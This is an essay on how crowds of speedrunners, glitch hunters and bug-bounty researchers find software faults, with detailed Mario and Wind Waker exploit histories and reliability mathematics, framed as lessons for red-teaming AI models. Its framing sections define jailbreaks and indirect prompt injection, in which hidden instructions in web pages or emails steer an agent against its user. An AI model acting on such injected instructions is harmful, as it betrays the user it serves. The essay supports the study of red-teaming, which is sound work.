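# How crowds find exploits in games and software, and what that means for red-teaming AI models

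## Glitches, exploits and red-teaming: the terms and the comparison

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible under agreed rules. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to the 1990s, when games began to track players' times. The shooter *Doom* could save a run as a small file of inputs, and players shared these files online to watch each other's runs inside the game. Speedrun.com, the most popular site for speedruns today, hosts over 5.4 million runs and has 2.4 million registered users.

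Many of those runs rely on faults that the game's developers missed. The players who find these faults are mostly hobbyists without the original source code, and some are still looking for new ones in games from the 1980s. Companies that build AI models now ask outsiders to do something similar by attacking a model and reporting how it fails. Whether these companies can learn from the players depends on how alike the two searches are, and comparing them requires some terms from both fields.

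### Categories, leaderboards and proof

Every speedrun belongs to a category, a set of conditions that the game's players agree on. In an any% run, the player only has to reach the ending, usually with glitches allowed. A 100% run must also complete most of the optional objectives, and glitchless categories forbid glitches. Some categories are specific to one game. *Super Mario 64* was designed to require at least 70 of its 120 stars, but it also has categories for 16 stars, 1 star and none, which exist because players found ways through doors and walls that were supposed to be solid.

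Each game has its own small community, and its members seldom regard a category as finished. *Re-curating the Accident* (Scully-Blaker, 2016) describes a runner of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* who told about 50,000 viewers that, after years of work, the players had solved the category. When he sat down to play it again months later, the other runners in the room laughed even before he conceded that the game never ends.

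To prove a time, the runner records the attempt on video and submits it with the time, category, platform and game version, as the site's guide *Submitting a Speedrun* explains. Volunteer moderators then watch the run and accept or reject it, generally within 21 days. They take the time from the video, not from the runner's own stopwatch. Under the site's *Moderation Rules*, they are expected to watch the whole run if it is the top time in a category, but may watch only a few portions of an unremarkable one. Each game's community decides how much proof it requires, and a run can fall short without anyone proving that the runner cheated. The *Site Rules* list splicing and faking among the grounds for a ban. Honest mistakes also get through, and in *Regarding the Board Verifiers* a team of volunteers admits that it may overlook a glitch in a glitchless run.

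### Glitch, exploit, vulnerability

A glitch is behaviour of a game that its developers did not intend. An exploit is a repeatable way of using a fault to get a result the developers meant to prevent. When Mario puts down a rabbit in *Super Mario 64*, for example, the program shifts him a few pixels backwards without checking what is behind him. It does this because the model of Mario carrying the rabbit is larger than the ordinary one. This unchecked shift is a glitch that most players will never notice. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how speedrunners use it as an exploit to get past a locked door. They carry the rabbit to the door, stand with their backs to it, let go of the rabbit, and come out on the other side.

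Players do not all use the words this way. Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* borrows a distinction from the YouTuber EZScape, who defines a glitch as an unintended mechanic with an unintended result and an exploit as an intended mechanic with an unintended result. On that view, letting the hero of *Ocarina of Time* die so that he reappears closer to the next objective would be an exploit. In the security sense, which is the one that carries over to other software, an exploit needs a fault, so dying on purpose is just clever play. Players have no settled theory, as *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) also found. For *Ocarina of Time*, they vote on which techniques a glitchless run may include and publish the list.

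Racers practise a route until their execution is nearly perfect, while glitch hunters test parts of the game that look fragile, often with tricks that worked in other games, since games share engines. Many people do both. A runner named Tomkinson told the broadcaster GPB that every speedrun begins with research, and that he wants to know why things work the way they do. Finding a glitch is also a separate job from finding a use for it. Cook and colleagues point out that players often come across glitches by accident and cannot see a use for them at first.

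Few people object to any of this in a single-player game. Backus (2025) interviewed six players for *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, and they minded exploits when they spoiled the game for somebody else. Computer security has roughly the same concern, which is harm to other people. A vulnerability is a software fault that an attacker can use to breach security, and a bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. A program can contain both glitches and vulnerabilities. OtterSec's *Pwning Minecraft* (2026) describes how researchers turned a four-byte memory error in *Minecraft* into remote code execution, which means running instructions they chose on another person's machine. They began with the code that reads images, because a *Minecraft* server can send its own textures to players who connect.

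Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it, with its owner's consent, to find its failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a systematic process in which dedicated individuals or teams look for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. The two main kinds of failure they look for are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. The US standards body, NIST, uses the term more broadly. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) covers direct prompt injection as well as this hidden kind, which it calls indirect. Training helps models resist these attacks. The second key update of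 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that success rates for prompt injection have declined over time, although Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* still puts the rate at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts.

### The five parts of a search

Speedrunners have long described their hobby as a search problem. Speed Demos Archive's *What is a speedrun?* describes a game as a tree that branches at every frame, the smallest step of the game's clock, when the player chooses an input. *Super Mario Bros.* runs at about sixty frames a second, so even if there were only four choices per frame, one second of play would contain 4^60 possible sequences, or roughly 10^36. Players can't try them all, so they use what they already know about the game to rule out branches, such as those where the character keeps walking into a wall.

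Any search for exploits has five parts. The target is the system under attack, and the attempts are the inputs that people or programs feed to it. The success check is how a searcher knows that an attempt worked. The other two parts are the searchers and the channel through which one searcher's find spreads to the rest. A search with many searchers who are only loosely connected is a distributed adversarial search.

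The same five parts also describe work on ordinary software. libcue is a small open-source library that reads cue sheets, the files that list how tracks are laid out on a CD. In 2023 it was found to have a vulnerability that let a specially written cue sheet make the library reach outside the bounds of an array. Turning that fault into an exploit takes further steps, including getting past several protections in the operating system. GitHub's *Cueing up a calculator* (2023) works through these steps and ends with an exploit that needs only a single click by the user to run the attacker's code on two common versions of Linux. People looking for faults in such libraries can also use fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for failures.

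| | *Super Mario 64* | libcue | A chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A game on a cartridge, unchanged since its release | Source code that anyone can read | A model and the filters around it, which the developer can change |
| Attempts | Controller inputs, by hand or through an emulator | Malformed files, written by hand or by a fuzzer | Prompts, long conversations, documents for the model to read |
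| Success check | Mario passes the door; the credits roll; moderators accept the video | The program crashes; later, the attacker's code runs | A person or an automatic judge decides that the reply breaks the rules |
| Searchers | Runners, glitch hunters, makers of tool-assisted runs | Maintainers, security researchers, fuzzers, AI agents | The developer's red team, hired testers, contestants, ordinary users, other models |
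| Channel | Videos, wikis, chat servers | A private report, a patch, then a public notice | Reports to the developer, forum posts, competition results |

Some of these entries are changing quickly. AI agents have only recently begun searching source code, and *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicted that much high-impact work, perhaps most of it, would soon consist of pointing an agent at a program and asking for unknown vulnerabilities. The success check is less clear-cut for the chat model than for the other two. A crash needs no interpretation, and neither does Mario standing on the wrong side of a door, but judges may disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful enough to count as a failure.

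### What 237 Mario glitches are made of

The history of game glitches is of little use to people who build other software if the glitches are peculiar to games. Forward and colleagues tested whether they are, using four games that Nintendo released between 1985 and 1996: the first and third *Super Mario Bros.*, *Super Mario World* and *Super Mario 64*. They took 237 glitches from lists on the Super Mario Wiki and worked out what programming weakness could have produced each one. They labelled the weaknesses using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses run by the non-profit MITRE, and added their own labels where none fitted. They then sorted the results into the broad families of an older scheme called the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, which has eight families despite the name.

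The largest family was "time and state", with 107 glitches, or 45%. It covers faults that arise when a program changes things in the wrong order or when several things happen at once. The most common type is incomplete cleanup, where the program fails to reset something it should have. In one level of *Super Mario Bros.*, if a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine, he can restart the level still climbing, on a vine that is no longer visible. Programmers of banking systems and web servers also make errors of this type, with more serious results.

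Seven weaknesses had no counterpart in the CWE, and they account for 58 glitches, about a quarter of the total. Twenty of these come from badly drawn boundaries, such as a ledge that lets Mario reach a roof he shouldn't. In fourteen, the game behaves as programmed but still surprises the player. In nine, the game runs out of room for objects, so an enemy may be present but invisible. The other four weaknesses are rarer: a change of state that ends too early, two objects that wrongly share behaviour, a correction that creates a new error, and a condition that the program should have checked again. Forward and colleagues think that most of the seven could also occur in other software; only badly drawn boundaries seem specific to games, and virtual reality may change that.

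About three quarters of the glitches fit a catalogue written for ordinary software, though some fit it loosely. The researchers put 29 under a catch-all code for exceptional conditions that a program handles badly, a code they themselves call suspect. They worked from what each glitch looks like on screen and did not inspect the source code, so every cause is an expert guess. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the first three games, but none of the 115 from *Super Mario 64*, out of 237 in total, because they say they lacked the skill. The wiki records glitches that players noticed and thought worth writing down, so the 45% is a share of those, not of all the faults in the code.

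Part of one trend in the data may also reflect differences between the labellers. "Time and state" rises from 28% of the glitches in the first game to 54% in the last, while errors in handling input fall from 50% to 5%. One researcher did the first round of labelling for the three older games and another did it for *Super Mario 64*, though they agreed on the final labels together with a third researcher. The proposed explanation for the trend is plausible: the programmers gained experience and better tools, and the code grew from about 8,000 lines to over 600,000, with far more state to manage.

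The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* shows how such a fault works. Mario should not be able to jump again until he lands, but he can if his foot catches a wall at the right moment. In every frame, the program first moves Mario according to his speed, without checking for obstacles, and then pushes him back out if he has ended up inside something solid. A separate routine handles the jump button and starts a jump if there is a block directly beneath him. When Mario runs into a wall with some speed, he sinks slightly into it. The wall is a stack of bricks, each of which counts as a surface, so he has something to stand on for one frame, about a sixtieth of a second. If the player presses the button then, the jump begins before the correction takes effect. Both routines work properly but run in the wrong order, a fault the CWE lists as Incorrect Behavior Order. To trigger it, a player must run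 into a wall, which is the sort of move that a sensible search leaves out.

The players found these glitches without many of the usual testing tools. According to Forward and colleagues, glitch hunters do not typically use fuzzing; they try to recreate isolated reports, or repeat the same actions in case something goes wrong. Nintendo had the source code and the people who wrote it. If the faults are mostly ordinary ones, the strangeness of games cannot explain why crowds of amateurs outpace professional developers at finding them, so the explanation must lie in how they search. AI developers, whose red teams are small and systematic, may therefore need crowds of their own. But the lesson may not apply to them, because they can alter a model at any time, unlike a game cartridge from 1985.

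## From an accidental crash to a repeatable exploit

A glitch that has happened only once is no use to a runner. Someone has to record it, reproduce it, work out the cause, and find inputs that trigger it reliably. Different people usually do these jobs, and work on a glitch can stall at any of them.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Ordinary play or deliberate testing | A surprise | Anyone, including casual players | The player shrugs it off as a random crash |
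| Recording | The surprise | A clip or a log of inputs | Usually the same player | There is no recording, or it leaves out the moment that matters |
| Reproducing | The recording | The same event on another machine | Players with emulators | Nobody knows the inputs, or the cause lies outside the game |
| Explaining | An event that someone can repeat | The steps in the program that lead to it | People who can read the game's machine code | The person with the right knowledge never hears of it |
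| Making a setup | The explanation | Inputs that work dependably | Makers of tool-assisted runs, then runners | Only a computer is precise enough, or consoles differ |
| Using it | The setup | A faster run or a new category | Runners and moderators | It costs more time than it saves |

The order of the stages can vary, and players sometimes have a theory years before they can test it. A crash in *Super Mario Bros.: The Lost Levels* went through all six stages in the usual order in just over a month.

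### The *Lost Levels* crash

*The Lost Levels* is a difficult sequel that Nintendo released in Japan in 1986. On 13 March 2025, a player called LuigiSidekick posted clips of it on Twitter, including one in which the game crashed in 8-4, the final level. GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* reports that the Nintendo Switch showed an error message and went back to the menu. LuigiSidekick was not part of the speedrunning scene, so runners did not see the clip at first. The Gold Split's *Mario's Next ACE* calls it a miracle that anyone noticed, because games crash all the time for all sorts of reasons.

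On 28 March, fifteen days after the clip of the crash appeared, Simplistic6502 came across the post on the chat server of NESdev, a community for people who write software for Nintendo's 1980s console. Simplistic6502 reproduced the crash in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and saw that it might allow arbitrary code execution, which means making the game run instructions the player chooses. By the next day, threecreepio had used it to jump to the ending, and the runner Kosmic was sharing a clip of this on Twitter. On 1 April, web2000 submitted the first full tool-assisted run, built input by input in an emulator, with a time of 7:44.818.

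It was not yet clear whether a person could do the same with a controller. threecreepio, LeKukie and Niftski worked out a setup that was just about possible by hand. Niftski managed it in the final level alone and then in a complete run, which beat his own world record by more than 12 seconds. That run was probably around 17 April, because the newsletter The Gold Split reported it the same day and had published its previous issue, *Week #38*, on 10 April.

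Players also had to decide how to classify the new run. An administrator of TASVideos, the site that publishes tool-assisted runs, at first planned to replace the existing record with it, since both runs follow the same route until the last level. Other members objected that jumping to the credits is a different goal from touching the axe at the end of the final castle. The site gave the run its own category.

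### What the firebar does to memory

*Submission #9613* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) explains the fault in the notes to that first run. (alexyweb is also known as web2000.) The game has six slots in memory for enemies and similar objects, and a list of six bytes shows which slots are in use. A zero means that a slot is free. Most enemies need one slot, but Bowser needs two, and so does the long firebar, a rotating arm of fireballs. When either appears, the program puts the first half in a free slot and then searches for another zero for the second half. This search does not stop at the end of the list.

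If the first half of a firebar takes the last free place, the search for a place for the second half continues into the adjacent memory. The first time this happens, the search reaches a byte that the game doesn't use, and the program writes a value there without doing any harm. The second time, that byte is no longer zero, so the search continues into another list, which holds the type of each enemy as a number. A green Koopa Troopa, one of the game's turtles, is type 0. The program treats this zero as free space and overwrites it, which turns the turtle into an enemy of type 132, which doesn't exist in the game.

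To move an enemy, the program uses the enemy's type to find the code that controls it. Type 132 sends the processor to a part of memory that holds data instead of code. The processor runs that data as if it were instructions, and the game normally crashes.

This crash was valuable because the processor lands three bytes before the place where the game stores the buttons that the two players are pressing. In threecreepio's method, the player first holds B and Select on the second controller. The number for those two buttons happens to be the instruction for returning to the normal program, so the game keeps running. Mario then takes damage, which changes a timer so that the processor moves on to the controller bytes. The buttons held then form an instruction to jump to another address, which the processor reads from the horizontal positions of two fireballs that Mario has thrown. With the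 fireballs at 129 and 170, the address is 170 × 256 + 129, or 43,649. The code there is part of the routine for touching the final axe, and it starts the ending.

### Carrying it to the original game

Once players understood the fault, they could predict where else it would work. In the notes to the first run, they identified *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, a version made in 1986 to promote a radio station, as another game where it should work, because its last level has nearly the same layout. 8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues (2025) used the fault there in December, in *Submission #10076*. On 14 February, HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026), in *Submission #10211*, cut nine frames, or 0.15 seconds, from the run of *The Lost Levels*. HappyLee, who had made the leading conventional run, was new to code execution and spent most of the time learning how it worked.

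According to the same notes, the original *Super Mario Bros.* was an unlikely candidate. It contains the same error, but none of its levels has enemies arranged in the way needed to create a glitched one. threecreepio began checking anyway on 30 March 2025, "confident that it was of course not possible". The most promising version was for the Famicom Disk System, a disk drive for the Japanese console. It has a glitched underwater area, part of the Minus World, where the program reads some of its own code as a list of enemies. This produces many Bowsers, each of which needs two places in memory.

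From April to October, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies the area would produce, giving up and returning to the problem several times. Mario can't stomp on enemies under water, and they don't turn round when they collide. Everything would have worked if one goomba, a small walking enemy, had gone right instead of left. On Christmas Day, threecreepio, Simplistic6502, Kosmic and another player, Lain, set up a chat to discuss the problem. While listing the obstacles with Kosmic again, threecreepio remembered that goombas turn into buzzy beetles once a player has finished the game. Buzzy beetles turn to face Mario when they land, so he could lead one to the right to fill the last place.

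This time the overflow changed the number that represents what Mario is doing, and the processor jumped to the registers of the graphics chip. Their values change constantly while the chip draws the picture, and threecreepio thought nobody could use them. But 100th_Coin had heard Kosmic say on a stream that the exploit was very close but impossible, and had asked for the details. He had just done a lot of research into what happens when the processor reads from that chip, for an emulator he was writing. He worked out that the processor would read the height of a squid swimming near Mario, which the player can control. He tested all 256 possible values and found about 20 that changed something potentially useful. Simplistic6502 noticed that playing as Luigi would shift some of these changes by one byte. One of the new options altered the code for power-ups, and threecreepio had full control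 of the game fifteen minutes after testing it.

By April 2026, as Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* reported, the players had shown that code execution was possible in the original game, but it did not make anyone faster because the setup takes longer than finishing the game normally. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* gives 5 minutes and 15 seconds for the shortest run. The exploit is also unreliable on real hardware. Kosmic got the run to work on a console at least three times, but success depends on how the clocks of two chips line up when the console powers on, and consoles with an early version of the graphics chip can't run it at all. Kosmic told Polygon, in remarks that Kotaku quotes, that the point was mostly the achievement of solving it.

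The first exploit took days and the second about a year, although many of the same people worked on both. In *The Lost Levels*, the crash landed three bytes from the controller inputs, and the people who saw the clip already knew how to exploit that. In the original game, the group needed someone who understood the graphics chip better than most emulator developers, and he joined because Kosmic had talked publicly about the failure.

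The fast case had a recording, a public post, and viewers with different skills. LuigiSidekick, who reacted on Twitter with "How the hell did I do that?", could not have explained the crash, and the people who could explain it had not run into it in decades of play. One quick success can't show which of these advantages mattered, but some slower cases lacked one or another of them.

### An upwarp that nobody could repeat

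The most famous unexplained glitch in *Super Mario 64* appeared in 2013, when a runner called DOTA_Teabag was racing another player through Tick Tock Clock, a level inside a giant clock, and Mario suddenly shot up to a higher platform. The stream captured it. According to a post on TASVideos, someone showed the clip to experts on the game in 2014 but got no response until they tried again in 2015. On 4 August 2015, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest reward offered for a videogame glitch*, the glitch hunter pannenkoek2012 offered $1,000 to the first person who could recreate the glitch. Digital Trends reported that claimants had to do it in an emulator and record their inputs, so that others could study them. The offer made the news well beyond the speedrunning scene, but the *List of unsolved glitches* on Ukikipedia, the game's community wiki, still has only the one sighting.

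Part of the trouble was that the recording showed the screen but not the controller. One player tried to rebuild the inputs from the video and matched 50 of about 300 frames, but those were the easy ones, before Mario can move. After that, the position of the analogue stick matters. A *Super Mario 64* expert called nim pointed out on TASVideos that small differences in the stick often move Mario by much less than a pixel, so nobody can recover them from a low-quality stream. The *Lost Levels* clip had no log of inputs either, but that crash was probably much easier to reproduce because it depends on which enemies are on the screen, which a viewer can see, and because the console's controller has only buttons.

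pannenkoek2012 got further by working on the memory directly. Nintendo Life's *A Rogue Space Particle Could Be Responsible* (2021) describes a script that flipped one bit of Mario's height at the right moment and sent him to the higher floor. The first byte of the stored height changed from 11000101 to 11000100. Because of the way the console stores fractions, this divides the whole number by four, from −4,207 to about −1,052. Heights in that part of the level are negative, so Mario goes up.

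The script shows that a single flipped bit can produce the jump, but it can't show what flipped the bit in 2013. The experts who discussed it on TASVideos reject the popular explanation, repeated by Nintendo Life, that a particle from space did it. By then, players had decompiled the game, which means turning the finished program back into readable source code. One of their main reasons was to find out whether software could cause the upwarp, and they found no path through the code that leads to it. Someone also bought DOTA_Teabag's console and found nothing wrong with its processor. The experts suspect some other hardware defect or an electrical disturbance.

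They found nothing that rules out a particle, but ordinary faults are a likelier guess. According to Ukikipedia, a moving block in the same level suddenly dropped in May 2020 while a runner called dumpdome64 was practising, and a single changed bit seemed to be the cause there too. The runner then had several more strange glitches, and the wiki's editors now blame the runner's hardware.

If the experts are right, nobody could have won the $1,000, because no sequence of inputs produces the upwarp. Players had seen it happen but couldn't reproduce it, and their most useful result was good evidence that they should stop trying. Getting that evidence took them years and a full decompilation. Until someone has done that work, an anomaly caused by something outside the software looks just like a very rare glitch.

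### The *Wind Waker* barrier

Speedrunners of *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* knew exactly what they wanted to skip but couldn't find a way to do it. Partway through the game, a magical barrier outside Hyrule Castle keeps the player from the final area, and runners had long thought that getting past it early might save an hour. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *History*, a dated log kept by the game's runners, records that one player got behind the first of the barrier's invisible walls in June 2010 and another tested a theory in October 2012, but neither effort led to a skip. The players eventually offered a bounty of at least $800, and they also saw many fake videos.

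On 16 August 2016 (the date given by Zelda Dungeon), a runner called Girtana1 posted a video from the high-definition remake. It showed Link on the far side of the barrier but not how he got there, and other players were so sceptical that Girtana1 took it down. Later that month, LinkOscuro also got through. Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* attributes this to a recently discovered glitch that gives Link enormous speed, along with some luck. For the next eight months, nobody could do it reliably or explain how it worked.

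The breakthrough was a better recording, made in April 2017 when Girtana1 got through the barrier again while running software that logged every controller input. rawmeatcowboy (2017), in *The Legend of Zelda*, reported on 11 April that players now had the data they needed. They used it to develop a method that worked fairly often, in which they lined Link up with a nearby wall and then slid him into the barrier at high speed. According to Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning*, runners were using the method in real runs within about a day of the recording. A tester who reports an AI model's bad answer without the conversation that led to it leaves the developer in much the same position as the players who saw Girtana1's first video.

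This method relied on a glitch that exists only in the remake, so players needed a different one for the GameCube original. This time they had an explanation before they had a working method. The original removes objects from the game world when it runs short of memory, and in May 2016 dragonbane0 proposed removing the barrier that way, but players had no quick way to fill the memory. On 27 June 2019, a player called R3D found a glitch that left an arrow stuck in Link's hand. LegendofLinkk reproduced it on 2 July, which gave players an unlimited supply of arrows, and on 5 July dragonbane0 performed the skip. As Kotaku Australia explains, the player fires arrows inside the castle until the game starts removing other objects to make room. The arrows stay in memory when Link goes outside, and the barrier is gone.

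dragonbane0's idea had waited just over three years, and the missing piece took eight days to go from curiosity to exploit. The any% record had stood at 3:48:17 for a year. By 28 July it was 1:15:20, as players found more ways to exhaust the memory and more parts of the game to skip.

The log also includes a find that went unnoticed for almost three years. On 2 August 2007, a player called FIERCELINKMASTER posted on a forum about Zombie Hovering, a trick that keeps Link in the air while the player mashes a button. Cerpin found it independently on 15 June 2010. KlydeStorm reproduced it by another method, and by 20 June players had used it for four different skips. The main difference was that by 2010 several people were hunting for glitches in the game every day. The 2007 post is in the log only because someone found the trick again, so there is no way to know how many other finds were never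 noticed.

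## Why a large, varied crowd finds rare faults

People had been playing *The Lost Levels* for nearly four decades before anyone posted a clip of its crash. Every exploit begins with someone noticing a fault, and how long that takes depends on how many attempts people make and how much those attempts differ. Software engineers worked out the effect of the number of attempts in the 1990s, and the arithmetic is fairly simple. The effect of variety is harder to measure, and researchers disagree about how much the evidence shows.

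### A fault that appears once in a million hours

Suppose a game has a fault that appears about once in every million hours of play. The developer employs fifty testers for a year, and together they play for 100,000 hours. The chance that they never see the fault is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. Two million people then buy the game and play it for ten hours each. They should see the fault about 20 times, and the chance that all of them miss it is less than one in 400 million.

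If everyone in the crowd starts at the same moment, together they match the testers' year of work in three minutes and should first see the fault after about half an hour.

These players don't need to be looking for faults or to know how the game works. Many sightings will go unreported, because most people who see something odd carry on playing. But if one in ten of the players who see the fault posts a clip, anyone who wants to explain it will have two clips to compare, whereas a lone tester who sees it once may never reproduce it.

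Players also lack the source code, which ought to make them less efficient than the game's testers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson considers the same handicap for beta testers, the outsiders who try a product before its full release. A company may have dozens of its own people working on the code for a year and then tens of thousands of beta testers. Anderson argues that the beta testers' effort soon far outweighs the insiders', even if bugs are 100 times harder to find without the source. In the invented game, that handicap would make the players' 20 million hours equivalent to 200,000 tester hours, still twice what the game's testers worked.

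### Why finds slow down but do not stop

A program has many faults, some far rarer than others. Suppose fault i appears with probability p_i on each independent attempt. The chance that nobody has seen it after t attempts is (1 − p_i)^t, and the chance that the next attempt reveals it for the first time is p_i(1 − p_i)^t. The sum of this second quantity over all faults is the expected number of new faults on the next attempt. If a developer fixes each fault as soon as it appears, the sum is also the rate at which the program still fails. On a game cartridge that is never changed, the sum is only the rate at which players find new glitches, because the old ones can still occur.

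No single fault can add much to this sum after many attempts, because someone has almost certainly found the common faults and the very rare ones hardly ever appear. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, differentiates p(1 − p)^t to find the worst case, p = 1/(t + 1), which gives a value just below 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. N faults can therefore contribute at most N/(et), a bound that Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) published in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. If a program starts with 100 faults and its developer fixes everything that turns up in 10,000 tests, the next test has less than a 0.37% chance of failing, however rare or common the faults were.

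The table describes an invented program with five faults, each ten times rarer than the one above it. The figures are the expected number of failures per million further attempts, allowing for the chance that somebody has already found and fixed the fault.

| The fault appears once in | After 1,000 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1,000 attempts | 368 | 0.05 |
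| 10,000 attempts | 90 | 37 |
| 100,000 attempts | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 attempts | 1 | 1 |
| All five faults | about 470 | about 47 |

Making ten times as many attempts cuts the failure rate to a tenth. After any given number of attempts, most of the failures come from the fault that occurs about once in that many attempts.

The same thing happens whenever faults are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many between one in 100 and one in 1,000 as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The number of faults with a probability near p is then proportional to 1/p, say k/p. Each contributes p(1 − p)^t, which is about p × e^(−pt) when p is small. The two p's cancel, leaving k × e^(−pt), and adding this up over all values of p gives k/t.

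Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, used this result to explain why software failure rates fall so slowly. The chance that any one fault survives falls exponentially with testing time t, but E. N. Adams had found that the failure rate of IBM's mainframe operating systems fell only as 1/t. Using methods from thermodynamics, they proved that the exponentials for single faults add up to k/t for a large system. This explains a rule that engineers already used, that they must test a program for at least 10,000 hours to get it to run for 10,000 hours between failures. Bishop and Bloomfield had earlier published a similar result under less general assumptions.

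The upper limit on the failure rate is more certain than the exact 1/t decline, which depends on how the faults are spread. Adams's figures fit an even spread for the rarer faults but include fewer common faults than an even spread would predict. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield assume that most faults cluster around a moderate rarity and get a less pessimistic bound.

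The law is only an approximation, but it helps explain why people are still finding glitches in games from the 1980s. Under an even spread, each tenfold increase in attempts turns up the same number of new faults. If people kept playing a game at a steady rate, they would find as many new glitches between its fourth year and its fortieth as between its fifth month and its fourth year. Real players lose interest, and glitch hunters don't try things at random, so the numbers are unlikely to match exactly.

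Anyone who needs only one fault also has an advantage. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs roughly that long to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 0.1%. Speedrunners are in the attacker's position because they need only one way past a locked door.

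### Different people try different things

So far, every hour of play has counted the same, whoever was playing. But people have different habits, and a fault that one player triggers often may be impossible for another to trigger, so the model needs a separate probability for each combination of fault and searcher. The chance that everyone misses a fault is then the product of their individual chances of missing it. If a tester's habits never produce the necessary inputs, that tester's chance of missing the fault stays at 100% however long they search.

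Suppose, in another invented game, that one player in a thousand likes to walk backwards through doors, and that doing so triggers a fault about once in 100 hours of play. Nobody else ever sees it. Two million buyers include about 2,000 of these players, and if each plays for ten hours, together they will see the fault about 200 times. A team of fifty testers has only a 5% chance of including one of these players, and a team without one will never find the fault, however long it works. Averaged over all players, the fault appears once in 100,000 hours, so a manager who looked only at the average would expect the team to see it once in a year.

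Testers meet this problem all the time. Brady and colleagues describe debugging teams that improve a program quickly until they reach diminishing returns, then pass it to another tester, who soon finds several important bugs. The team has thoroughly tested the part of the program it knows how to reach, but it can learn almost nothing about the rest from its own failure rate. Brady and colleagues therefore recommend testing in parallel, because each tester will then find bugs more often than if they took turns. Some of those finds will be duplicates, and studies of open-source software have measured how often this happens.

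The second half of Bishop's paper has the best measurements of how changing a program's inputs affects it. One of his two test programs calculates a nuclear reactor's power from instrument readings and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He ran it for 10,000 cycles on each of three kinds of random input: readings spread evenly over the possible range, clustered in the middle, and clustered at the two ends. He recorded how often each piece of code ran and used this to calculate how far the bound on the failure rate would rise if somebody tested the program on one kind of input and then used it on another.

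The bound rose by at most a factor of 1.21 after testing on evenly spread readings, but after testing on readings from the middle of the range, it rose by a factor of 346 when the inputs then moved to the ends. Much of the program deals with extreme values. The mid-range readings seldom reached that code, and six of the 140 pieces of code that could run never did. Bishop also calculated a worst case for any possible change of inputs, and the safest of the five patterns of test inputs he compared leaned slightly towards the extremes. A glitch hunter who keeps running Mario into walls is similarly testing extreme cases.

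These factors apply to a bound, not to actual failures, so Bishop checked them against known faults. He measured how often each of the reactor program's 12 known faults appeared under each kind of input, then calculated how the failure rate would change if the inputs changed after testing. Moving from middling readings to evenly spread ones greatly increased the failure rate, though it stayed within the predicted limit. For the other program, which the European Space Agency used to analyse antenna arrays, the predicted factors were only 1.1 and 3.8. The effect of a narrow search therefore varies greatly between programs. Results from two programs can't show how large the effect would be in a game, and a random number generator is much simpler than a crowd of people.

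### Thirty-five bug bounties

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) looked for the same effect among people. The paper used public records from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, and fitted power laws to the rewards that 35 programmes had paid up to February 2016.

| What they measured | How it changes | For example |
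|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in a programme with h researchers | h^1.10 | Twice as many researchers find 2.1 times as many bugs |
| Bugs found per week, t weeks after launch | t^−0.40 | Week 32 brings a quarter as many as week 1 |
| How often one person makes a k-th find in a programme | k^−1.85 | A tenth find is about 70 times rarer than a first |
| That person's total reward after k finds | k^1.40 | Ten finds pay about 25 times as much as one |

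The expected payoff from staying with one programme keeps falling, because a researcher's chance of another find falls faster than the rewards rise. By the tenth find, it is about a third of what it was for the first. Researchers do better by moving between programmes. When finds are counted across all programmes, the frequency of a k-th find falls only as k^−1.05, so a tenth find is about 11 times rarer than a first, and the expected payoff rises slightly.

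Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person brings a particular set of skills and ways of thinking, and soon finds most of what these can reveal in one piece of software. They present this as a validation of Brady's theory. They therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well. They are doubtful about Uber's bounty, which was designed partly to choose security experts to hire, because in their view this treats researchers as substitutes for one another when they are complements.

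The figure of 1.10 would be strong evidence for this view if all 35 programmes were alike, but they were not. Under the 1/t law, doubling the number of identical searchers adds only a fixed number of finds, whereas in the data the total more than doubled. But a large product has more bugs and also attracts more researchers, which could make the two numbers rise together. The same study found that popular websites and programmes with higher average rewards received more reports. News of early finds may also attract researchers, so causation could run both ways.

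Another problem is that the data record rewards, so they probably leave out anyone who searched and found nothing. If every researcher in the count has at least one find, the number of finds is bound to rise with the number of researchers. The study shows how finds are shared among those who succeeded, but it doesn't show how many people it takes to produce a find.

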